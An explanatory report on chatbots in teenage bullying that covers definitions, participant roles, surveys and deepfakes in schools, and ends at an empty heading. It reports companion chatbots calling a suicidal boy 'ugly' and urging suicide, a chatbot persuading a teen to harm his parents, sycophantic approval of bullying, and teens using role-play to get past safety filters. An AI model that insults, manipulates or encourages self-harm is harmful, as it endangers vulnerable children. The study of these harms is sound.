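# Chatbots in adolescent bullying: as tools, targets and aggressors

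## What bullying is, and the parts a chatbot can play in it

Bullying is repeated aggression, intended to harm, against someone who has less power in the situation. Cyberbullying is bullying through phones, social media, games or other digital means. Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language, and most now run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Chatbots can be involved in teenage bullying as tools, when one pupil uses a chatbot to write an insult or fake a picture of another; as targets, when a teenager abuses the chatbot itself; and as aggressors, when a chatbot insults or threatens the teenager using it. Teenagers also turn to chatbots for help after others have bullied them.

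Whether the word "bullying" fits all of these cases depends on a definition that researchers worked out decades earlier, in schoolyards.

### The definition and its trouble online

Research on bullying began in Scandinavia in the 1970s. *Bullying as a Group Process in Childhood* recounts that the first researchers called it "mobbing", by which they meant schoolchildren repeatedly ganging up on the same victim. Most of the field still starts from the definition by Dan Olweus, a psychologist who worked in Norway. As quoted in *Cyberbullying and Empathy in the Age of Hyperconnection*, he says a person is bullied when they are exposed, "repeatedly and over time", to negative actions by one or more people and have difficulty defending themselves. This definition contains two of the three usual criteria for bullying, repetition and an imbalance of power. The third is intent to harm. According to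 the review *Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, researchers agree more on these criteria than on how often something must happen to count as bullying.

Each criterion excludes some behaviour. A child who knocks another down by accident is not bullying, because there was no intent. A single furious exchange at the bus stop lacks repetition, and a long feud between two equally strong and popular pupils lacks an imbalance of power. In *School bullying* (2013), Olweus strongly emphasised the difference between bullying and aggression in general.

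Intent has given researchers the most trouble because nobody can observe it directly. *Measuring 8 to 12 year old children's self-report of power imbalance*, which developed a questionnaire for primary school children, dropped intent from its definition partly for this reason. It also describes a substitute borrowed from law, which is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that the behaviour would cause harm. *Bullying/Victimization Experiences, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, Mental Resilience and Self-Compassion in Adolescent Students* sets out a newer definition of bullying as a damaging social process in which perpetrators are drawn in more by group dynamics than by any wish to hurt.

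The requirement that bullying be repeated has loosened too. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, a review from January 2026, reports that most researchers accept a single act as bullying if it does severe damage or is very likely to happen again. Young people's definitions are looser still. *Understanding and defining bullying* notes that children rarely mention intent, repetition or power when asked to define bullying, and that girls mention the effect on the target more often than boys do. So a pupil who ticks "yes, I was bullied" on a survey may be reporting something that Olweus would not have called bullying.

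The standard definition of cyberbullying, by the psychologist Peter Smith and his colleagues, is nearly the same as Olweus's, but adds that the bully uses "electronic forms of contact". The other criteria, as quoted in the University of Stavanger's *Cyber bullying* (2015), are that the act is aggressive, intentional and repeated, and that the victim cannot easily defend himself or herself. Electronic contact makes each of these criteria harder to apply.

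A victim can experience repetition even when the aggressor acts only once. For example, a boy sends a humiliating photograph to one friend, who forwards it. By evening half the year group has seen it, and the victim keeps encountering it. *Divergent Perceptual Processes on Cyberbullying Between Victims and Aggressors* cites researchers who argue that an image spreading this way can do the same recurring harm as a stream of messages.

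A power imbalance is harder to identify online, because physical strength matters little and the sender may be anonymous. NetFamilyNews, a blog on children's life online, quotes researchers who say it is often impossible to know who started an online incident, let alone whether that person has more power. Some researchers therefore add anonymity and publicity to the criteria for bullying. Anonymity can itself give the sender power, because a victim cannot answer, avoid or report someone they cannot identify.

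Intent can be hard to judge in a text message. The message carries no tone of voice, and its sender does not see the reader's face. The same words can be a joke between friends or a deliberate humiliation. According to the blog, people now also call fits of anger and pranks gone wrong "cyberbullying", which leads to bad school policy.

Even so, cyberbullying seldom happens on its own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Overreacting to Cyberbullies?* reports Olweus's observation that a large majority of those who said they had bullied others or been bullied online said the same about traditional bullying. If that still holds, a pupil who asks a chatbot for an insult is probably continuing bullying that began offline.

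### The parts children play

Olweus's definition has two people in it, or a group and one person. Most bullying has an audience as well. Salmivalli, Björkqvist and colleagues (1996), in *Bullying as a group process*, studied 573 Finnish pupils aged 12 to 13 and sorted them by what each did when somebody in the class bullied somebody else. The resulting participant roles are bully, helper, reinforcer, outsider, defender and victim. (Researchers call the helper an "assistant", a word that invites confusion with AI assistants.)

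All of these roles appear in the following scene. A class is waiting for its maths teacher. Lena begins to imitate Omar's stammer, as she has on most mornings this term. Jonas joins in and holds Omar's bag out of reach. Two girls at the next desk laugh. Most of the class look at their books. Priya tells Lena to stop and, when that fails, goes to find the teacher. Lena is the bully and Omar is the victim. Jonas, who joined in but didn't start it, is a helper. The girls who laugh are reinforcers, the students looking at their books are outsiders, and Priya is a defender.

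Suppose that Omar, who is bullied himself, spends the lunch break tormenting a smaller boy. He is a bully-victim, someone who both bullies others and is bullied. *Comparisons Between Adolescent Bullies, Victims, and Bully-Victims on Perceived Popularity* classified 6.5% of the adolescents it studied as bully-victims based on their own reports, and 5.2% based on their peers' reports. *Teachers Can Make a Difference in Bullying* cites evidence that bully-victims are worse adjusted psychologically than either bullies or victims.

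The roles matter because much of what a bully gets out of bullying comes from the people watching. *Participants' Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds* explains that they provide attention, status and a sense of power over others. They can also withhold these rewards, but seldom do. *Peer Victimisation in Early Childhood; Observations of Participant Roles and Sex Differences* describes an observational study of children aged 6 to 12 in which peers were present in 85% of bullying episodes, took an active part in 32% and intervened to stop the bullying in 10%. Another team of observers argued that children who only watch encourage the bully, who may take their silence for consent.

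Findings on bystanders are less consistent for online bullying. *Bystander Roles in Cyberbullying*, a short review, describes studies in which about six in ten adolescents were outsiders and between a quarter and a third were defenders, and another in which more than half were defenders. Differences in how researchers classify adolescents probably explain as much of this variation as differences in how adolescents behave.

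### The chatbots teenagers use

Nearly three-quarters of American teenagers and nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but a user who has ticked the age box may still be younger.

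"Chatbot" covers several kinds of product:

- General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer questions and write text on almost any subject. ChatGPT leads by a wide margin. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 59% had used it, against 23% for Gemini.
- Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, present themselves as a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. In the Pew survey 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI. The company has since disabled its chatbots for under-18s, as Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported.
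- School tools, such as the tutoring program Khanmigo, work within a subject or an assignment. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 young Americans, found that 41% of those aged 13 to 15 and 47% of those aged 16 to 17 had used one.
- Image makers produce or alter pictures and videos on request, either as separate apps or inside a general assistant. About 45% of teenagers had used one in the same survey. They are the likeliest source of a deepfake, a realistic image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI.

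These kinds of chatbot overlap. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, defines a companion chatbot by its design and marketing but concludes that the distinction is not useful for policy. Any general assistant that can hold an emotional conversation can serve as a companion, and people use them that way. In bullying, too, one pupil can ask a homework helper for a cruel poem and another can go to the same program for comfort.

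### Tool, target, aggressor

**The chatbot as aggressor.** If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot bully anyone under Olweus's definition, however vile its output. UNESCO's looser definition, quoted in *Causes of bullying among young people and protective mechanisms and preventative factors*, leaves out intent and describes bullying as unwanted aggressive behaviour that is repeated, involves an imbalance of power and causes harm. A companion character that belittles a lonely fifteen-year-old every evening comes close to meeting this definition, though the imbalance of power is doubtful. Unlike Omar with Lena, the fifteen-year-old can end the contact by closing the app, but that may be hard for someone who has come to depend on the character.

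The reasonable-person test is more useful here because it directs attention to people. A program cannot foresee anything in the legal sense, but a company that sells teenagers a character with a cruel streak can foresee a good deal. The definition based on group dynamics also does not require intent, but it fits chatbots badly because it concerns the norms of a peer group, and no chatbot belongs to one. It is therefore fair to call some chatbots "aggressors" because of what they put out, but no one has shown that they are "bullies". When a classmate sets up a character to torment somebody, the intent is the classmate's and the chatbot is a tool.

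**The chatbot as target.** Nobody has shown that a chatbot suffers when a user insults it, and without someone to suffer there is no victim in Olweus's sense. Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026) accept this in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?* and use the term "bullying-like behavior" for domineering and verbally aggressive acts towards something the user perceives as a social target. To measure it, they reworded six items from a standard bullying questionnaire, so that "I called people mean names" became a statement about calling the AI names. They dropped the items on physical harm and exclusion, which make no sense for a chatbot.

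That approach is sensible, but a score on such a questionnaire describes the person typing, so it cannot be used to count victims. It may still bear on bullying among people, since bully-victims reported more of this behaviour than anyone else in the sample. However, all 289 participants were adults, with an average age of about 23, so we can only guess what the result implies for a fourteen-year-old. Good evidence that chatbots can suffer would change the answer to whether they can be victims.

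**The chatbot as tool.** The definition clearly still applies when Lena has a chatbot write her insults, because she intends the harm, repeats it and has the power, just as she would if she wrote them herself. How to think of the chatbot's role is an open question.

A chatbot can write the insult itself, which makes it different from a pen. Some people see the two as alike, since nobody blames a pen for a cruel note or expects its manufacturer to prevent one. But a chatbot asked for "something funny about Omar" picks the weak spot, finds the rhyme and offers five more versions, even for a pupil who couldn't have thought of any of this alone. Similarly, an image generator can give a pupil with no skill and no friends a picture that the whole school will look at. In that case the tool has helped to create the imbalance of power as well as the insult.

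The helper is a better comparison on these points. Classroom helpers follow the bully's lead and do not start the attack, and a chatbot gets involved in the same way. Victims still see helpers as bullies. Even "helper" may understate what a chatbot contributes. *Perceived Teacher Responses to Bullying Influence Students' Social Cognitions* asked pupils to name classmates who bully, and its description of a bully included those who "always find new ways of harassing someone". Language models are good at inventing such ways. In the same study, nominations as bully, helper and reinforcer were so closely correlated that the researchers examined whether they could treat them as a single measure, so the line between leading and helping is blurred among children too.

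The comparison with a helper is misleading about blame. Jonas could have stayed in his seat, and a teacher can hold him to account for not doing so. With a chatbot, the pupil who asked and the company that decided how the program would respond to such requests share the blame. The company's ability to make a chatbot decline them is also the clearest difference between a chatbot and a pen.

### Replies as roles

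A chatbot can respond to the same request in different ways, and its replies can be matched to the participant roles. Suppose Lena asks it to write a post mocking Omar's stammer for the class group chat.

| What the chatbot replies | Nearest role |
|---|---|
| The post, ready to paste | Helper |
| Approval: the idea is funny, or Omar had it coming | Reinforcer |
| A refusal and nothing else | Outsider |
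| An objection, a question about what is going on, or a way to get help for Omar | Defender |

A single reply can fit more than one row. A chatbot that writes a post for a bully and adds a string of laughing faces both helps and reinforces. A subtler risk is that it approves of the bullying without writing the post, because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is in the wrong. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025), Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California San Francisco, says that when a child opens a conversation about sex or violence, a chatbot will by default engage and reinforce. This is a clinician's judgement about related subjects, so chatbots still need to be tested on bullying itself.

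Comparing a chatbot that only refuses to an outsider may seem harsh, since *Meta-Representational Skills in Bullying Roles* calls the attitude of outsiders essentially aggressive. It found that the outsider role was positively associated with the hostile roles and negatively associated with the helpful ones. Refusing is a little better than watching, because a child who watches gives Lena an audience, while a chatbot that refuses gives her nothing and takes up some of her time. But the refusal does not improve Omar's situation.

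The same study mentions two narrower roles related to the defender: the mediator, who tries to reconcile bully and victim, and the consoler, who comforts the victim without intervening. The consoler is the obvious model for a chatbot when Omar is typing to it, but the role is limited because comfort alone does not stop Lena from bullying him.

This analogy fails in two important ways. A chatbot has no standing in the peer group. Bullies are often popular and set the norm for the class, and *A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* gives this as a reason why school programmes such as Finland's KiVa work through bystanders, because bullying becomes less attractive when classmates who matter to the bully object. Lena loses some standing with the others when Priya objects, but not when a chatbot objects on a private screen, and she can close the window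 or try another product.

A chatbot also usually gets only one side of the story. Priya has watched the whole term, but the chatbot has only a few lines from one person, who may be lying or may sincerely believe that the other one started it. Bully-victims are harder still, because Omar can truthfully describe what Lena does to him and then ask for something to use on the boy he torments at lunch. Taking the user's side, as a good friend might, will therefore sometimes help a bully, but treating every angry pupil as a suspect will fail victims who only wanted to know what to say back.

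### What kinds of evidence there are

To show that chatbots make bullying worse, or could make it better, researchers would need to know how often teenagers bring bullying situations to a chatbot, what it replies, what they do next, and what happens to the target. No existing kind of study follows all of these steps.

Surveys of teenagers and schools address the first link, but they depend on what people notice and admit. In the study of adolescents that counted bully-victims, 2.2% of participants described themselves as bullies, while peers identified 13.2% as bullies. News reports and court cases prove that something can happen but not how often, because the shocking cases are the ones that reach newspapers and courts. Records of real conversations contain the actual words on both sides, but they often lack the user's true age and don't show what happens after the teenager puts down the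 phone.

Researchers can also test chatbots using a simulated child, which is a language model instructed to write as a child would. This allows many comparable tests and puts no child at risk. The tests show how a chatbot replies to particular wording, but not whether real thirteen-year-olds write that way or what they would do with the answer. Laboratory experiments, including some in which a computer excludes people from a game, can test whether one thing causes another, but they often involve adults and mild, brief unkindness, since no ethics board would permit real bullying. Trials of school programmes come closest to measuring bullying among real children. Those programmes were designed to change how classmates and teachers behave, so applying the results to a chatbot is an inference.

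JCOTS found little population-level evidence establishing whether chatbots cause emotional harm. It attributed this partly to the lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots. For bullying, even more basic evidence is scarce. To trace one insult from the chatbot request to the classroom, a researcher would need the company's records, the consent of the pupil who requested it and the target's account, and would have to ask for them during the school term.

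## Surveys of teenagers and schools

Surveys can reach thousands of teenagers whose experiences never appear in newspapers or court records. Several American surveys of young people now cover chatbots, and other surveys of pupils and school staff cover deepfakes. Bullying is seldom their main subject, so most of their figures relate to it only indirectly.

### Harm that teenagers report from chatbots

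Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who direct the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 and published the results in 2026. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot at least once.

Of those users, 85% gave entertainment as a reason, 60.1% friendship and 49.2% emotional or mental health support. People more often give such reasons for using a companion chatbot than for using a homework helper. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) also calls the chatbots in the study "AI companions". The results may therefore not apply well to a pupil who uses ChatGPT only to finish an essay.

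The researchers asked about 13 kinds of harmful interaction. The table gives the main ones with their percentages.

| What the teenager reported | Share of users |
|---|---|
| The chatbot asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% |
| They felt that it manipulated or pressured them | 23.1% |
| It encouraged unethical or illegal behaviour | 18.7% |
| It shared false information about them | 17% |
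| It encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 13–15% |
| It was dishonest | 12.1% |
| It was biased | 9% |

Teenagers also said that a chatbot had encouraged risky activities, drawn them into inappropriate conversations or pressed them to reveal secrets. Some felt that it was monitoring them.

Altogether, 47.1% reported at least one of the 13 harms, but the university's summary gives this figure once as a share of chatbot users and once as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. 47.1% of users would be about 28% of all teenagers, while 47.1% of all teenagers would be about 78% of users. The figure is much more likely to be a share of users, because both Gallagher and Hinduja describe it that way, with Hinduja referring to "nearly half of young users".

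Neither account lists insults from a chatbot, or encouragement to hurt somebody else, among the harms. The survey therefore provides little evidence about chatbots as aggressors in the sense that matters most for bullying. The closest item, on unethical or illegal behaviour, would include a chatbot that urged a teenager to take revenge by posting someone's private messages, but it would also include one that offered to write the teenager's history essay.

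"Encouraged" is also the teenager's own description of a conversation that nobody else saw. Suppose Omar asks whether he should post the messages, and the chatbot replies that he has every right to be angry. Some pupils would call that encouragement and others sympathy. The answer also doesn't show who raised the idea. Gallagher uses the same 18.7% twice, first for users whom a chatbot encouraged to do something unethical or illegal, and then for teenagers who used role-play to get past its safety filters. A chatbot that suggests a bad idea unprompted needs a different remedy from one that a teenager has tricked into suggesting it, but a single percentage can't separate the two cases or show whether the teenager acted on the idea.

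Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers, including uncomfortable requests for personal information, pressure to reveal secrets, and encouragement towards risky behaviour or self-harm. Chatbot use differed little by age, so differences in use alone do not explain the gap. Thirteen-year-olds may choose different products or find it harder to steer a conversation away from trouble. They may also interpret the survey questions differently, since a request for a home address could alarm a 13-year-old but only annoy a 17-year-old.

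Boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers more often than others. The researchers called the finding on sexual orientation counterintuitive because earlier work had found higher online risks among LGBTQ+ young people. A second survey should check these group differences. Until then, the age difference deserves designers' attention because 13 is the usual minimum age.

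### Asking a chatbot for help after bullying

Few children seem to consult a chatbot after somebody bullies them online. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 in 2025 and described the results in *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026). Of the children who said someone had bullied them or made them uncomfortable online, 7% sought advice from a chatbot or AI companion, compared with 15% of those who reported an online sexual interaction.

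The 7% is a share of all the bullied children, including those who never use chatbots. Two-thirds of the whole sample had used one. If the same was true of the bullied children, about one in ten of the chatbot users among them asked a chatbot for advice.

The category is also wider than bullying, since many things online make a child uncomfortable without being aggressive, let alone repeated. Thorn leaves this part out of its subtitle, which mentions only "kids who were bullied online". The real rate for bullying could be higher or lower than 7%. The question was also limited to online experiences, so it would miss Omar if Lena mocked him only in the classroom.

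The comparison with sexual interactions rests on small numbers. About 27% of the sample reported such an interaction, and 15% of those, roughly 40 children, turned to a chatbot. The comparison suggests that children take some kinds of trouble to chatbots more readily than others, but it can't establish the size of the difference precisely.

Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a broader question. It reports that 30% of minors had gone to a chatbot when something confusing or scary happened to them or to someone else. Yet only 29% of minors in the same survey had used a chatbot for sensitive or personal purposes of any kind. The two percentages may come from separate questions or have different bases. Either way, the 7% is the better guide to bullying.

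The survey had no direct question about why children turn to AI. Thorn suggests that a chatbot may feel immediate, private and nonjudgmental. Shame might then explain part of the gap between 7% and 15%, since nearly half of the children who told nobody about an online sexual interaction said they felt embarrassed and feared judgement. Bullying often has witnesses, so a bullied child may have less to hide and more people to talk to. This explanation is a guess, however, and some bullied children are deeply ashamed.

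Knowing whom else the child told would be more useful. A chatbot's task is much easier when the child has already talked to a parent than when the chatbot is the only confidant. After online sexual experiences, children used blocking and reporting tools more often than they asked a friend or an adult for help. If bullied children behave the same way, some of the 7% probably told a chatbot and no one else.

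### Deepfakes at school

Surveys offer more evidence on fake pictures than on written insults. They have put the question to several groups of people:

- Thorn asked teenagers about deepfake nudes of themselves and of other young people.
- The Youth AI Safety Institute asked teenagers about AI-made sexual material more generally, as reported in CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material*.
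- Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, the newest in a series of surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, questioned 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. They also questioned 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of children in grades 6 to 12.
- RAND, a research organisation, asked school principals about bullying with deepfakes during the 2023 and 2024 school years.

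| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Teenagers | Somebody made a deepfake nude of them | 4% |
| Thorn | Teenagers | They saw a deepfake nude of another child or teenager | 7% |
| CSBA | Teenagers | They saw AI-made sexual material showing themselves or someone they know | Almost 25% |
| Laird and colleagues | Students | They heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school | 12% |
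| Laird and colleagues | Students | They heard of any deepfake of someone at their school | 36% |
| Laird and colleagues | Teachers | They heard of any deepfake of someone at their school | 27% |
| RAND | Principals | Their school had bullying that involved deepfakes | 13% |

The 4% is the only figure for targets, and it leaves out those who never find out because the person who made the image kept it private. In the survey where 7% of teenagers had seen a deepfake nude of another young person, another 13% weren't sure whether they had. The much higher figure from the Youth AI Safety Institute may partly reflect its wording, since "someone they know" can include adults and explicit material covers more than nudes.

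Many more pupils hear about a deepfake than are targeted by one. If one fake picture became notorious in a school of 1,000 pupils, all 1,000 could truthfully tell a surveyor that they had heard of it, although it had only one victim. If a third of schools had one such picture each, about a third of pupils nationally would answer yes. The 36% figure therefore shows that deepfakes are a familiar part of school life, but it isn't a rate of victimisation.

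The 36% doesn't measure bullying either, because the definition of a deepfake that Laird and colleagues used covers a fake video of the headteacher breakdancing as well as a humiliating picture of a classmate. Students reported sexual deepfakes a third as often as deepfakes of any kind. More students (26%) had heard of real intimate images being shared without consent at their school than had heard of fake ones. EdCal's *Survey* (2025) reported that, in the previous year's survey, 43% of the teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school said it showed a member of staff.

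Students were more likely than teachers to know of a deepfake. EdCal attributes such gaps to incidents that adults in authority never learn about. This is plausible, but the samples also differ, since the students were all in high school and the teachers taught grades 6 to 12.

The trend is unclear. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) surveyed 1,316 students a year earlier, and 40% of them had heard of a deepfake at their school. With samples of this size, a fall from 40% to 36% is borderline statistically significant. Over the same year, the share of parents who had heard of one rose from 17% to 27%. Since the students' figure did not rise, parents were probably learning about deepfakes that their children already knew about.

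RAND's question comes closest to bullying as researchers understand it, because it mentioned bullying by name. Principals of older pupils were more likely to report it, with 20% of middle school principals and 22% of high school principals doing so. These figures don't show how many pupils were involved. A school's incident may be a single clumsy picture, or it may resemble the Louisiana case that Hollingsworth (2026) described in *AP report*, in which fake nudes of several girls spread through a middle school.

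RAND's percentages are probably too low, even for the years they cover, because principals can report only what reaches them and many pupils may not know where to take a complaint. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 11% of students said their school had told them whom to inform about a sexual deepfake, and only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on such images with them. Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many educators still knew little about the risk.

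### Whether AI use leads to harm

Some of these surveys also found that harm correlates with AI use. Laird and colleagues found that 61% of students who said their school used AI in many ways had heard of a deepfake of someone at the school, compared with 16% of those who reported little or no AI use there.

The data are cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether a school could prevent deepfakes by giving up its AI tutoring program. Schools that use a lot of AI may have pupils who are already keen on it, or may be larger, with more people who could appear in a deepfake. The students also reported both the AI use and the deepfakes. A pupil who pays attention to AI will notice more of it in lessons and hear more about deepfakes from other pupils, which would produce a correlation even if the schools were identical.

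Research on chatbots and teenagers' mental health has the same difficulty. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found that most studies are cross-sectional. One such study linked children's use of generative AI to aggression and attention problems. AI may make some children more aggressive, but aggressive children may also be more drawn to it, or something else, such as little supervision at home, may contribute to both.

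Surveying the same people more than once can help researchers work out the order of events. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that did this with Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worsening mental health. The study did not concern bullying, but it shows how easily researchers could get the order wrong if they found that bullied teenagers use chatbots more, since the bullying may well have come first.

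To find out whether chatbots increase bullying, researchers could survey the same classes about chatbot use and bullying at the start, middle and end of a school year. They could then check whether pupils who took up chatbots went on to bully more than similar pupils who did not. Any difference could still have another cause, such as new friends who introduced a pupil to both.

### Asking teenagers about the harm they do

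In these surveys, teenagers mostly report what has happened to them. None of the results above shows how many have used a chatbot to write something hurtful about a classmate, which is the most basic thing to know about chatbots as bullying tools.

The closest figure comes from an earlier Thorn survey, reported by Education Week (2025), in which 2% of young people said they had made deepfake nudes. Of those, over 30% had depicted minors, more than half had shared images with friends or people at their school, and 27% had kept them to themselves. The last three percentages are based on a very small group, and the 2% is probably too low because it counts only people willing to admit to something that may be a crime.

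A question about text would be less frightening to answer, but teenagers seldom describe themselves as bullies. Lena may think of her post about Omar's stammer as a joke. The question should therefore describe the act without judging it, for example: "In the past two months, have you used an AI chatbot to write a joke, message or post that made fun of someone at your school?" Researchers could then ask whether the chatbot wrote it, the pupil sent it and the person it mocked saw it. This would distinguish a pupil whose request for an insult the chatbot refused from one who posted the chatbot's insult to the class group chat.

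Asking the targets would not fill the gap. The target of a deepfake usually knows it is fake, because the event in the picture never happened. But if Lena sends Omar a cruel poem, he has no way to tell whether she wrote it herself or had a chatbot write it. Only Lena and anyone who can see her conversation with the chatbot would know.

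## Reported incidents and records of real conversations

Some of these conversations come to light when a parent finds a chat history and sues, a counsellor looks at a client's browser, a teacher reads a school chatbot's log, or monitoring software records what a child types. People rely on these accounts when they make strong claims about chatbots and bullying, as an Australian minister did in 2025.

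### "AI bullying kids"

In October 2025 Australia's education ministers agreed on a national plan against school bullying. The next day Jason Clare, the federal education minister, told reporters that AI chatbots were "now bullying kids". He said the chatbots were humiliating children, calling them losers and telling them to kill themselves, according to the Australian Department of Education's transcript, *Press conference*.

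Clare had learned this the day before in a briefing from Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, who runs Australia's online safety regulator. He said his "jaw dropped". He had earlier told an interviewer that the briefing would cover preparations for the country's ban on social media for under-16s, according to a Department of Education transcript, so chatbots were probably not the main item on the agenda.

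Clare repeated the claim in two television interviews that weekend, but the details varied. At the press conference he had said he had "heard stories overseas" of children killing themselves. On the breakfast programme *Today*, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Transcript*, he said that children overseas had killed themselves because a chatbot told them to. On Sky News, in an answer the department also published, he was asked where the AI bullying was happening. He named TikTok and Snapchat, where the Commissioner had said a lot of online bullying takes place, before mentioning messaging services and chatbots. He did not name a chatbot, a child or a country in any of the three appearances.

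Inman Grant's public statements from the time differ in emphasis. That month eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. When she announced the notices, she mentioned sexually explicit conversations and concerns that chatbots may encourage suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but not insults. Cyber Daily's *'Clear and present' danger* (2025) reported that in September she had said schools were finding 10- and 11-year-olds who spent up to six hours a day with chatbots, most of them sexualised. She may well have given the ministers examples of insults in private, but the word "losers" seems to be publicly traceable only to Clare's account of the briefing.

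The overseas deaths are easier to identify. SBS's *AI 'supercharging' bullying, minister warns* reported Clare's remarks alongside an American lawsuit from October 2024, a US Senate hearing in September 2025 at which bereaved parents said chatbots had encouraged their children's suicides, and an Australian counsellor's account. If Clare had the American cases in mind, "bullying" describes them poorly. Encouraging a suicidal child to die is worse than most bullying, but it can happen in a conversation that is affectionate throughout and has none of the repeated hostility towards a weaker person that Olweus described.

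The label has practical consequences. Under the ministers' plan, a school has two school days to respond to a complaint, and Clare wanted it to talk to the children and both sets of parents. When the insults come from an app, the school has no other child or family to talk to. It can comfort the pupil and warn the parents, but only the company can change what the chatbot writes.

### A boy with fifty companions

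The counsellor's account is much closer to what Clare described. *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm* (McLennan, 2025) describes a lonely 13-year-old boy in Victoria who was struggling to make friends. He told his youth counsellor, whom the article calls Rosie, that he had been talking to people online. During a session she saw more than fifty tabs open in his browser, each with a different AI companion. He switched between them and considered them friends.

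Rosie said that some of the companions told the boy he had no chance of making friends and called him "ugly" or "disgusting". He was suicidal at the time, and when he turned to one chatbot for something like therapy, it urged him to kill himself.

This case has several features of bullying. More than one character attacked his looks and his lack of friends, as school bullies often do. Early Scandinavian researchers, who thought of bullying as a group ganging up on one child, might have recognised the pattern. But the characters were not a group. They had no information about one another, and several may have run on the same language model. Nobody has shown that any of them intended to hurt him, either.

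How much blame the companies deserve depends on details missing from McLennan's article, which identifies neither the products nor what the boy typed before the insults. Some of these services let users write their own characters or talk to familiar ones from films and television. If the boy had opened a chat with a famous villain, the insults may have been part of the role, which would make them easier to foresee but no less hurtful. If a character sold as a supportive friend insulted him, that would suggest a worse design failure.

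The ABC programme that first reported the story could not verify it because the counsellor owed her client confidentiality. She saw the tabs herself, but she may have heard about the insults from the boy. Her account is still worth taking seriously, since she had little to gain from inventing it and did not condemn companion chatbots outright. She said they can give validation and a sense of warmth to young people who have no community.

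### Lawsuits against Character.AI

The American lawsuit that SBS mentioned is almost certainly the one over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a mental breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in October 2024 and, the article also reports, accused it of sexually and emotionally abusing her son.

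Emotional abuse overlaps with bullying because both can include belittling someone, but it also includes manipulation by a partner who seems loving. The relationship in this case was a romance, and a filter that blocked every insult would not stop a character from professing love to a 14-year-old and keeping him talking.

Several more families sued, and Character.AI settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. In a lawsuit that goes to trial, each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses, so a judge or jury may see the whole conversation rather than only the passages one side chose to quote. The settlements ended that process, and they don't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths or whether the company was responsible.

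Some reports also involve threats to other people. Raffaele Ciriello, a University of Sydney researcher whom McLennan interviewed, mentioned a teenager who showed intent to kill his parents after a chatbot persuaded him to, but did not go through with it. In terms of participant roles, that chatbot would be a reinforcer or worse, and its targets would be the parents rather than the user. However, Ciriello gave only an outline of the case, so it is unclear who first raised the idea.

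Character.AI may soon have a new owner. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and still faced private lawsuits and government investigations in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

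Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November and backed by an investment firm, won the bidding for the app, which is still running. It offered $24.7 million in cash as part of a package worth over $32 million. Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. A Delaware court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the seller expects to complete them around the end of the month.

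The sale also affects chat records that could serve as evidence. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to the transfer of chat histories from about 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI has since promised, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the buyer will not receive accounts or data of under-18s. This presumably covers only users whom the company has identified as under 18, so the chats of a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date could still go to the buyer.

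Those chats are extremely private, which is a good reason to keep them from a buyer. They may also be the largest record of how companion characters talk to teenagers. If the company deletes them, nobody will be able to check how often its characters insulted a child. A court could let independent researchers count such messages under strict conditions before any deletion, though the children never agreed to that either.

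### Pupils who turn AI on a classmate

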